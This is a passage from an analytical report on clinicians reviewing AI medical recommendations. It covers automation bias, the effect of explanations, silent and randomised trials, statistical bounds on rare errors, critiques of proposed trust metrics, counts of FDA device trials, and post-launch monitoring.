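The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so doctors who copied it would have made 65 errors instead of 129. The published counts suggest that about 100 of the 129 errors were on images the AI got right and about 30 on images it got wrong. The doctors therefore accepted about 92% of the AI's right outputs and were wrong on somewhat less than half of its wrong ones. These rates are close to those of the invented reviewer in the model above, who accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Each image had a single right answer, so the bottom row of the table applies.

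Expertise did not prevent this. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors rejected its answer in 34% of cases, compared with 16% for senior residents. Only 11 of the professors' 26 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. Professors were more accurate than senior residents at the first diagnosis (78.7% against 65%) but less accurate at the final one (89.7% against 93.8%). Junior residents did worst when they rejected the AI's answer, reaching a correct diagnosis in 8 of 48 cases.

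The AI probably did better in this study than it would elsewhere. The images came from the hospital that supplied its training data, and the investigators kept only those on which two specialists agreed, which removed many hard cases. The doctors may also have learned something in the three months between readings. That would exaggerate the fall from 467 errors, but it would not explain why doctors who had the AI's answers did worse than the AI.

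In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these stops may have been reasonable, since the physicians' own first doses varied widely and nobody knows the best dose for a given patient. But stopping so many safe recommendations would be a serious burden in practice. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. They would probably also become less alert because they would see so few unsafe recommendations.

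### Whether review can lower accuracy

As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch but about as many correct outputs that they might wrongly change. Suppose the system errs in 5 of 1,000 cases instead of 50, and the reviewer behaves as before, with errors unrelated to the system's. She accepts 2 of the 5 wrong outputs, adds a fraction of an error on average when she replaces the other 3, and changes about 12 correct outputs to wrong ones. The total is about 14 errors, nearly three times the 5 the system would have made alone. By this argument, mandatory review of a very accurate system harms patients.

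The arithmetic is right, but it treats every error as equally harmful. Review prevents between two and three errors and adds about 12, so it still reduces overall harm if the errors it prevents are more than about four and a half times as harmful as the ones it adds. They may well be, because a tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a slightly unsuitable choice of antibiotic, and the physicians in the intensive care simulation did best with plainly extreme doses.

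The argument also depends on the clinic knowing the system's error rate. The clinic knows only the rate on past cases, which may come from another hospital. If a software update raised the rate from 5 to 50 overnight, the extra errors of an unreviewed system would go uncorrected until somebody noticed. A reviewer would stop some of them and might raise the alarm, but she could easily miss a slower decline because she sees one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about the Epic sepsis model, whose poor performance went unrecognised in routine use.

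Review also makes a named doctor accountable, which its defenders rightly value, but this does not mean she will catch errors. A patient can ask her why she chose a drug, whereas responsibility for an unreviewed output is spread over a developer, a hospital and whoever switched the system on. But if she signs for 150 outputs a day with no time to check them, she takes the blame for errors that the clinic gave her no real chance to find.

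Limiting when the reviewer can reject outputs might keep most of the benefit. If she overruled the accurate system only when she could name a specific danger, she might reject 2% of the right outputs instead of 10%, while still rejecting three in five wrong ones. The total would then be slightly under 5, a little better than with no review. It is unclear whether doctors can be that selective.

### Explanations

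The obvious way to help reviewers tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones is to show them why it gave each answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups that each diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's answer, one as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one with step-by-step reasoning.

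Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give only partial support to that conclusion:

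| Format of the advice | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | When it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five (first item) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the model was wrong, radiologists did far better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no better than with a bare answer. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the bare answer because radiologists accepted more of the right diagnoses and the model was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). In the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. The rates for wrong diagnoses rest on only four to seven cases per format, and they include radiologists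 who would have made the same mistake unaided.

These explanations seem to reduce the rejection of good advice more than they reduce automation bias. That is still useful, because many errors in the eardrum study came from rejecting right answers. The list format looks safer than it is. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options feel like a complete set, so the reader stops looking for a sixth.

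Other studies give little reason to expect explanations to expose errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that misleading answers from a model hindered physicians, and that revealing its reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. In the intensive care simulation, the 19 physicians with working eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they looked no more often at the explanations on it. They also did not return significantly more often to the patient's chart or monitor, where they could have checked the dose.

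Greengrass gives a reason in principle to be wary of explanations. A reviewer can check a fixed rule's output partly by reading the rule, but a model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer, so the reviewer has two outputs to check. For the knee visit, a link to the kidney result would be more useful than a paragraph about why the kidneys matter.

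### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make the doctor commit to an answer before the system shows its own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues, describes a supervision model in which trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. This gives them practice in reasoning unaided and prevents the system's answer from shaping their first thoughts.

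The drawback is that late advice, good or bad, tends to have less influence. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions had very little effect once physicians had formed a hypothesis. In the intensive care simulation, every physician prescribed a dose before seeing the recommendation, and they still changed their doses in 46% of trials after seeing it. Advice can evidently still influence physicians who have already chosen a dose, but that study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much difference the order made.

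Whether clinicians should commit to an answer before seeing the system's output depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that committing first cuts their acceptance of wrong outputs from 40% to 25%, and of correct ones from 90% to 80%. If the system errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and its errors are unrelated to the clinician's, wrong final answers rise from 35 to 40, because rejecting more correct outputs adds more errors than rejecting more wrong ones prevents. If the system errs in 150 cases, wrong final answers fall from 81 to 71. A clinic might therefore ask for a first answer only on the kinds of question that its system often gets wrong.

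Recording doctors' first answers also helps a clinic distinguish errors that the system caused from errors that the doctors would have made anyway, which it can't do if it stores only the final decision. Yi and colleagues needed each doctor's earlier diagnosis to count the errors that doctors corrected and those they introduced.

### Second physicians and planted errors

A second doctor can check the reviewer, but not every case needs one. In the intensive care simulation, physicians asked for a senior opinion in 57% of trials after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one. Their doubt was therefore a useful but noisy sign that a recommendation was unsafe. It also depended on rank, since junior doctors asked in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

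Disagreement between the clinician and the system may be a better trigger for a second review. In the bottom row of the table, where the clinician accepts 40% of wrong outputs and 119 errors remain, the clinician rejects 125 outputs, 95 of which are right. Each rejection could go to a second physician, who sees both answers without knowing which is the system's. If that physician picks the right answer 80% of the time when one of the two is right, the total falls to about 48 errors. The 80% is a guess, but the gain would be large even at 70%. At five minutes each, these reviews would take about ten hours per 1,000 cases.

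This arrangement cannot catch the 20 wrong outputs that the clinician accepted, because nobody disputes them. Finding them requires a second physician to judge a sample of accepted cases without seeing either the output or the first doctor's decision. Knowing that a colleague had approved the output would give the second physician another opinion to defer to, in addition to the output itself.

A clinic could also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial. It would add a few faulty outputs to the ordinary queue, and if a reviewer accepted one, the software would withdraw it before it took effect. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the clinic could estimate that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and they have to be rare, or reviewers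 will be more alert than usual. At one in every 100 outputs, planting 50 errors takes 5,000 reviews. None of the experiments above tested whether planting errors also makes reviewers catch more errors.

### Minutes per case

All these remedies take time. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a primary care physician usually processes about 150 inbox messages a day in an hour and a half, or about 36 seconds per message. If an AI system drafted every reply and the doctor spent three minutes checking each draft against the record, the inbox would take seven and a half hours a day.

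Drafting should save her some writing time, but the saving is uncertain. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. A draft that needs both checking and rewriting may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

With an hour and a half available, the doctor can skim 150 drafts or check 30 properly. Suppose that 5% of the drafts contain an error, which is 7 or 8 a day. If skimming catches a third of them, in line with the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, she stops 2 or 3. If careful checking catches 60% of the errors in the drafts she reads, but she picks her 30 at random and sends the rest unread, she stops about one. Careful checking catches more errors than skimming only if the 30 drafts contain more than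 56% of them, so the clinic needs a way to pick out the risky drafts. Even then, the other 120 go out without review.

Allowing more time does not guarantee a more careful review, either. In the eardrum study, doctors had up to a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, with or without the AI's answer. To tell whether outputs are being checked, a clinic should therefore measure how long reviewers spend on them as well as how long it allows. It can also limit the number of outputs to what reviewers have time to check. If a proper check takes two minutes and a doctor has 40 minutes a day for the task, she can properly check at most 20 outputs a day.

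## Evidence needed before the role is granted

A clinic can limit outputs to the number its reviewers have time to check, but it still has to decide whether those outputs are worth checking. "Sufficient confirmation of reliability" could mean that the system's outputs are accurate, that clinicians make better decisions when they see them, or that patients' health improves as a result. Developers usually have evidence of accuracy, but accuracy doesn't guarantee the health benefit patients need.

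Accurate outputs may fail to improve decisions. In the first Goh trial, GPT-4 did very well alone but hardly helped physicians who had access to it. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies of AI support for diagnosis and found no robust evidence that it improved clinicians' performance. That review first appeared in 2021, before current LLMs, and some later trials, including the one with GPT-5.4, have been more encouraging.

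Better decisions may not measurably improve patients' health. Drug interaction alerts modestly change what doctors prescribe, but the pooled trials are inconclusive about whether fewer patients come to harm.

A system with high sensitivity may bring only a small benefit to patients, and that benefit cannot be calculated from sensitivity alone. In the invented clinic that writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, the system flags 18 of 20 conflicts, a sensitivity of 90%, and raises 49 false flags. Suppose the doctors would have noticed 8 of the 18 conflicts themselves, and that they act on 6 of the other 10. If one in ten of those 6 conflicts would have hurt the patient, the system prevents about seven injuries a year. Suppose the false flags also lead doctors to change 5 sound prescriptions a month, and one in twenty of those changes does harm. That adds three injuries a year. The net gain is about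 four fewer injuries a year in 12,000 prescriptions, which may well be worth having.

### Tests on past local cases

The easiest evidence to gather comes from the clinic's own records. Experts decide what the right output would have been in each past case, and the clinic compares their answers with the system's. Because the experts can label every case, including those the system didn't flag, misses are easiest to count at this stage. The clinic can also run several models on the same cases, as Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend, and deliberately include unusual cases.

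Old records include information that arrived after the clinician's decision. If a kidney specialist's letter arrived the day after the naproxen prescription, a system that reads the whole record will find the conflict far too easily. The clinic therefore has to cut off each record at the moment of the decision.

The evaluation also needs a standard for correct answers, which is difficult to set when experts disagree. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on software for examining tissue samples, suggests using a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests or the patient's later outcome. None of these is perfect. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a tool for ultrasound scans of patients with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by trapped urine. The investigators counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. But surgery also depends on the patient's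 wishes, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines, so a model could score well partly by predicting what surgeons do.

A system's score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple alternative. Without that comparison, a hospital might buy software that performs no better than a printed list. Vasey built an algorithm that suggested prescriptions for patients with complications after surgery. It did no better than a list of the most common prescriptions when scored on how many of the drugs actually prescribed appeared among its top ten suggestions. When the scoring took account of how common each drug was, the algorithm did 12% better in relative terms.

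Past cases cannot show how clinicians would respond to the outputs. They also record only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If the man with the painful knee took naproxen, his record cannot show how he would have done on paracetamol. *AI as an intervention* recommends statistical methods that estimate such outcomes from old data, but these generally work only if the records contain the reasons doctors treated similar patients differently.

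### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases but clinicians don't see its outputs. During the knee visit, it would read the man's record when the doctor opened the prescription form and store its warning where she could not see it. This can reveal problems, such as delays, that old records don't show. Last week's kidney result may not reach the system until the evening, or the system may take two minutes to produce a warning when the doctor signs the prescription after one.

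*High Time for Pathology AI* says a silent trial can assess speed, technical reliability and compatibility with the hospital's data, as well as accuracy on incoming cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds how often patients fall outside the group the system was designed for. It also recommends locking the model before the trial, since otherwise the results may come from a mixture of versions.

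Doctors do not see the system's warnings during a silent trial, so they cannot come to rely on them. The trial can therefore measure how many conflicts doctors catch unaided and which others the system would have flagged. In the invented clinic, the trial would show that doctors already notice 8 of the 18 flagged conflicts, so the warnings could help with at most the other 10.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the UK's National Health Service. AI software ranked chest X-rays without showing radiologists the results, and staff reviewed its outputs afterwards. They used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents for live use. Because the trial changed no patient's care, hospital governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

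Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported technical scores such as positive predictive value, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients, and some of those checked much more thoroughly than others. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. When a vendor claims that its product "passed a silent trial", a hospital therefore still needs to know who checked the outputs and against what.

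Hiding the outputs also creates an ethical problem. If the system flags a tenfold overdose, a review three weeks later is no use to the patient. A pharmacist outside the care team could read the most serious warnings the same day and call the doctor when the danger is real. The clinic would still count the prescription as an error the doctor missed, so the trial would lose very little information.

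A silent trial cannot measure time saved, because nobody uses the outputs, and it cannot show whether doctors would accept the right ones.

### Small supervised live use

To learn how clinicians respond to the outputs, a clinic has to show them to some clinicians. Doing so already grants the AI the role of recommendation support, though only with a few people and for a limited time. A sensible trial might involve five doctors for two months, with a pharmacist rereading all their prescriptions, flagged or not. The earlier stages provide the case for starting this trial, and its results help decide whether to extend the role to the other clinicians.

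The main guideline for reporting such studies is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. According to the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, investigators should describe the intended patients and users, current practice, and the system's place in the care pathway. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises the guideline's concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. DECIDE-AI does not set a standard that a system must meet, so a study could satisfy all 27 items while reporting that its system is dangerous.

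*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, lists useful things to measure in live use: changed decisions, review time, additional investigations and errors with clinical consequences. Additional investigations are easy to forget, but a checker that prevents one bad prescription and prompts 40 unnecessary blood tests may not be worth using. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that investigators should record how clinicians review, override and act on recommendations without waiting to establish accuracy first.

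Small live studies are good at finding obvious problems, such as a warning that hides the allergy field or drafts that doctors send without reading, but they provide weak evidence of benefit. The first users tend to be enthusiasts and know they are being watched, and without a randomised comparison group nobody can tell what they would have done unaided.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison. Each function of recommendation support needs a somewhat different design:

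| Function | Comparator | What to randomise | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and drafts | Clinicians with their usual references, writing their own text | Clinicians or clinics | Quality of the final plan, judged blind, and patients' recovery; for drafts, total time and errors in the text sent |
| Mismatch warnings | The alerts the clinic already uses | Clinicians, wards or clinics | Serious errors that reach patients, whether or not the system flagged them |
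| Escalation | The present order of the queue, including any sorting by staff | Whole queues, by department or by week | Time to treatment and harm among all urgent patients, including those the system missed |

A weak comparator, like those in the copilot and PreA trials, makes any system look good.

Randomising patients is simplest, but it works badly when one patient's treatment affects another's. A doctor who receives a warning about naproxen on Monday may remember it on Tuesday with a patient in the comparison group, so the trial understates the benefit. It also understates alert fatigue, because she receives warnings for only half of her patients.

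Randomising patients who share a queue can make software appear to save time when it doesn't. In the earlier example of a doctor who is busy 80% of the time, the average wait was 40 minutes with or without software that flagged a fifth of the cases. Suppose a trial applies the software to a random half of the patients, while everybody stays in the same queue. By the same formulas, patients in the software group wait 36.5 minutes on average and those in the comparison group 43.5. The software would appear to save seven minutes per patient, although it has only pushed the comparison group back in the queue. Switching the software on or off for the whole queue from week to week avoids this, provided the backlog clears between weeks.

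Trials that measure harm to patients also have to be large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients harmed without and with the system, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to detect a fall in drug injuries from 2% to 1.5%. Randomising clinics instead of individual patients raises that number, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. With 100 patients per clinic, even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.01) doubles the total to about 43,000.

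Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after a device reaches the market, with results for different groups of patients. This would be a big improvement on current practice, but such trials are still small for rare outcomes. With 1,000 patients in each arm and an injury rate of 2%, a trial could reliably detect a reduction only if the rate fell to about 0.6% or lower, and it would be even less able to detect changes within particular patient groups.

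Large trials take time, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the version under test may be obsolete before the trial ends. Requiring every hospital to run its own would be unreasonable. If a trial elsewhere used a similar version, with similar reviewers and patients, a local silent trial could check whether the system is about as accurate as it was in that trial. AI Consult, a system used in Kenyan clinics, is unusual in having both an audit of live use and a randomised trial. For a tool that drafts routine letters, a comparison of time and errors may be enough. A filter that keeps cases away from clinicians needs evidence of its effect on patients, because clinicians don't see those cases and can't correct its mistakes.

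### Ruling out rare harm

The 3 ÷ *n* rule for samples of discarded messages also applies to serious errors. A system that makes none in its first 300 cases might still make one in every 100. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

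The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To bound the serious error rate at 1 in 1,000, a clinic needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. In the invented clinic, that is three months of prescriptions and, at three minutes each, 150 hours of expert checking. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of market clearance. With one case from each of 500 patients and no serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.6%.

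A bound of 1 in 1,000 isn't especially strict. In a clinic that writes 12,000 prescriptions a year, it allows up to 12 serious errors, counting those the reviewers later catch.

Requiring zero serious errors also rejects many good systems. A system whose true rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. The clinic could instead collect more cases and allow one error in about 4,700 or two in about 6,300, which would keep the bound at 1 in 1,000. If it allowed two, the same system would pass about 65% of the time. The clinic has to choose the rule before it sees the results, because otherwise it can keep adding cases until the system passes.

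The calculation depends on conditions that real tests often break:

- **Checkers must recognise the errors.** If they notice only 60% of them, the bound becomes 5 ÷ n, and the clinic needs 5,000 clean cases.
- **Cases must be independent.** Ten repeat prescriptions for one patient provide much less information than ten patients do.
- **Cases must include the dangerous kind.** If only 150 of the 3,000 patients have reduced kidney function, the bound for them is 2%.

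The last condition is particularly important for warnings. At a prevalence of 2%, 3,000 prescriptions contain about 60 conflicts, and a checker that flags all 60 could still miss one conflict in 20 in later use. Adding past cases with known conflicts would take less effort than collecting more ordinary prescriptions and would also allow a more precise estimate of sensitivity. But the added cases would inflate the positive predictive value, so the clinic should calculate that figure from the ordinary prescriptions alone.

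### Calibration, rewording and patient groups

An overall error rate can hide several weaknesses, including unreliable confidence scores, which matter if the clinic uses them to decide which outputs to show. The usual test sorts outputs into bands by stated confidence and compares each band's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Ye and colleagues warn that the result can depend on how the tester draws the bands.

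Wide confidence bands can hide miscalibration. Suppose a system gives 100 outputs 90% confidence and another 100 outputs 70% confidence, and gets 80 right in each set. If all 200 outputs are grouped in one band, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so calibration looks perfect. Separate bands show that the system is overconfident by 10 points in the first set and underconfident by 10 in the second. Narrow bands reveal more of these errors but need more cases, since 100 outputs are enough to estimate a band's accuracy only to within about 8 points either way.

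LLMs may also change their advice when the same patient is described in different words. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which formatting, the order of options or an early hint altered the answer, and they suggest reporting the range of performance across several versions of the input. A clinic could take 200 cases, have a clinician write five versions of each with the same meaning, and count the cases in which the advice changes in a way that matters. If the system is 95% accurate on every version and its errors occur independently across the five versions, 23% of cases will have at least one wrong answer. If it fails on the same cases every time, only 5% will. The second pattern is better because the clinic can learn which cases to keep away from the system.

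Consistency alone proves little, because a system that always recommended paracetamol would be consistent. The clinic should also change details that ought to alter the advice, such as replacing the kidney result of 38 with 83, and check that the advice changes.

Averages across all patients may hide poor results for some of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 9 of 34 trials linked to FDA-authorised AI devices reported any analysis by patient group. Three covered race or ethnicity, and none covered language. Five of the 12 heart trials excluded pregnant women, though clinicians might still use the devices on them in an emergency.

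The invented clinic would have trouble filling such gaps with a month's data. If a tenth of its patients need an interpreter, about 2 of the 20 conflicts will involve them, too few to estimate sensitivity, so the clinic would have to collect extra cases from that group. It makes sense to start with groups for whom the system has an obvious way to fail, such as patients with short records, notes in another language, or doses that depend on weight.

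### The 16 proposed metrics

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose 16 metrics for deciding how far to trust a system. They do not say which metrics need clinical experts to label cases, so the last column of this table is based on the metrics' definitions.

| Part of the system | Metric | What it measures | Expert labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic core | Rule Coverage Rate | Share of clinical scenarios that explicit rules cover | Yes |
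| | Rule Consistency Index | Stability of the rules' outputs after updates | No |
| | Update Traceability Coefficient | Share of rule changes with a documented clinical reason | No |
| AI assistant | Context Relevance Precision | Share of the information given to the model that bears on the question | Yes |
| | Context Freshness Index | How current that information is, with weights | For the weights |
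| | Semantic Consistency Rate | Share of answers that stay the same after rewording | Sometimes |
| Tiered escalation | Escalation Precision | Share of escalations that really needed a higher tier | Yes |
| | Tier Cost Coefficiency | Cost of one case at each tier | No |
| | False Positive Attenuation | Reduction in false positives from one tier to the next | Yes |
| Human supervision | Review Burden Index | Average review time per case | No |
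| | Override Rate | Share of outputs that a reviewer changes | No |
| | Signal-to-Noise Ratio | Critical cases as a share of all cases that reach people | Yes |
| Whole system | Evidence Trail Completeness | Share of outputs with a complete trail of evidence | No |
| | Calibration Error | Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | Yes |
| | Autonomy Boundary Compliance | Share of actions within the permitted role | No |
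| | Operational Stability Index | Variation in key metrics over time | Depends on the metric |

Some of these metrics are useful. Context Freshness, for example, addresses the risk of outdated results, and software can calculate much of it from timestamps. But Zabolotnii and colleagues have set no thresholds and have not tested whether systems with better scores are safer. At least six of the metrics need experts to label cases, which is slow and expensive.

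None of the 16 metrics directly measures missed cases or what happens to patients, so a system can score better while becoming more dangerous. In the earlier example, clinicians received 200 messages from three tiers of models, 81 of them urgent, and another 19 urgent messages never got through. Suppose the clinic makes the last model stricter, so that it passes on only 60 urgent messages and 20 others. The share of urgent messages among those clinicians read rises from about 40% to 75%, which improves both Escalation Precision and the Signal-to-Noise Ratio. False Positive Attenuation at the last tier improves from fivefold to about thirtyfold. The other metrics need not get worse, but the number of lost urgent messages rises from 19 to 40.

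Other measures are ambiguous. Like override rates for drug alerts, the Override Rate does not show whether anyone read the outputs, and the Review Burden Index also falls when reviewers start to skim.

The metrics also don't combine into an overall result. Zabolotnii and colleagues draw on the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, which gives rules for calculating how uncertainty at each step affects the final measurement. They suggest that these rules fit their layered system, but they don't work through a calculation. A clinic with 16 scores would still have to decide whether a good freshness score makes up for a poor calibration score.

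Adding two measures would help more than refining the existing list. The first is the share of serious problems found in a random sample of cases that the system left unflagged or discarded. The second is the rate of serious errors that reach patients. Both need expert labels and are harder to improve by showing clinicians less.

### How much evidence exists

In a paper published in August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2% of all the devices) had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 devices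 and only three linked trials.

These figures probably understate the evidence. The investigators found trials mainly through links in the FDA's device summaries, some of which they could not open. They also searched for published studies by device and manufacturer name, which could miss a hospital's trial that does not name the product. In their table, they list 4 of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. Some devices, such as software that sharpens images, do not need an outcome trial. But even if the true number of devices with patient-centred trials were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the total. Most of the devices reached the market by a route that requires equivalence to an earlier product but not a new trial.

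*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) counted 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. Of these, 3,259 (38%) tested systems on past data and 1,802 (21%) were silent trials, so most could not show any effect on decisions. Another 3,368 gave recommendations to clinicians or patients and were designed to measure the effect. Only 768 studies concerned treatment recommendations, the category closest to proposing alternatives. Half of all the studies enrolled 193 participants or fewer.

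Differences in sponsorship partly explain why there are thousands of registered studies but only 34 trials linked to devices. Academic and non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of the registered studies, while companies sponsored 32 of the 34 linked trials. Many of the academic studies presumably test software that never reaches the market, or test marketed products but do not appear in the FDA's summaries.

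Rokach's count is a preprint by a single author who relied on LLMs to classify the records, and some of the results look odd. Ear, nose and throat medicine is the busiest specialty, with 1,994 studies, well ahead of cancer. Rokach attributes this to the field's many endoscopy systems. Another possibility is that a search for the abbreviation "ENT" also matched words such as "patient" and "treatment", although nothing in the paper confirms it. The number of studies of systems that act without a person reviewing each decision also differs between two of Rokach's classifications, with 184 in one, mostly of automatic insulin delivery, and six in the other.

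It is unknown how many of the 8,532 studies require human review. Rokach distinguishes systems whose recommendations a clinician must always judge from those whose output triggers an action without mandatory review, but publishes no count for either group. Subtracting the 184 from the total would not give the number, because the remainder includes silent trials, studies of old data and systems that can reroute patients without a clinician's approval.

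Vague records would also complicate a new count. In *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.5 classify a random sample of 100 registry entries. They agreed well on which studies did not really use AI, but less well on how people interacted with it, particularly where the entry gave too little detail about the role of health professionals. To find out whether clinicians in a trial reviewed every output, a hospital will often have to ask the investigators.

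## Monitoring, model changes and withdrawal

A trial result describes one version of a system, in one place, with one group of reviewers, and all three change. The vendor replaces the model, the clinic takes on a nursing home's patients, and the doctors who took part in the trial leave or get used to the software. Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice, data or the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at the next, so good results elsewhere offer limited protection.

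A clinic that has granted the role therefore has to keep measuring, with little guidance on how. Okunola reports in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that US and European regulators stress monitoring but specify no methods for detecting drift, and that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to do it routinely. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), based on a US consensus process with over 200 participants, also found no established methods and called for national safety monitoring and reporting.

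### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Monitoring a warning by checking whether the predicted harm occurred gives misleading results when the warning leads clinicians to prevent that harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If a doctor responds to the alert by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, the record contains an alert with no event after it.

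Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and that treatment prevents 30 of the 40 events that would otherwise have occurred among them.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Events among 900 unflagged patients | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

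The alerts are the same in both columns, but a hospital that read the second column naively might withdraw a model that prevents 30 events per 1,000 patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If the alerts affect patients only by prompting treatment, the true values are:

- **Positive predictive value:** observed value + (events prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged) = 10% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 40%
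- **Sensitivity:** 1 − [events among unflagged patients ÷ (all observed events + prevented events)] = 1 − [10 ÷ (20 + 30)] = 80%

It is hard to know how many events the alerts prevented. Ansari and colleagues estimate this from the treatment's effect and the increase in the number of patients treated. In the example, 100 more patients get treatment, which lowers their risk by an average of 30 percentage points. If the hospital wrongly believed the reduction was 15 points, it would estimate the positive predictive value at 25%. The estimate also fails if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the record.

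In simulations, the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% of its true value once the model had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, while the corrected value stayed close to the truth. The work is a preprint, and the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient.

A simpler remedy is to hide the alerts for a random share of patients and measure accuracy on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger patients once staff have built their work around the alerts. A silent trial raises the same ethical problem, but here the clinic already has evidence that the warnings help.

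Stable accuracy after launch can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get treatment. These tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner than they did before the model was used. The model then separates long from short survivors even better than before, because withholding treatment has shortened the lives of patients it already expected to die early.

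They also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model whose predicted risks match actual outcomes both before and after launch is useless for deciding on treatment. If 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% had the event before anyone saw the prediction, and 40% still do, then acting on the prediction has not changed how often the event happens. Predictive accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to keep or withdraw a system.

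Mismatch warnings largely avoid this problem. The naproxen warning was right because the man's kidney result was 38, regardless of what happened to his kidneys afterwards. An expert can judge that warning from the record, but can't judge a prediction about the next six hours that way.

### Checks that don't rely on the reviewer

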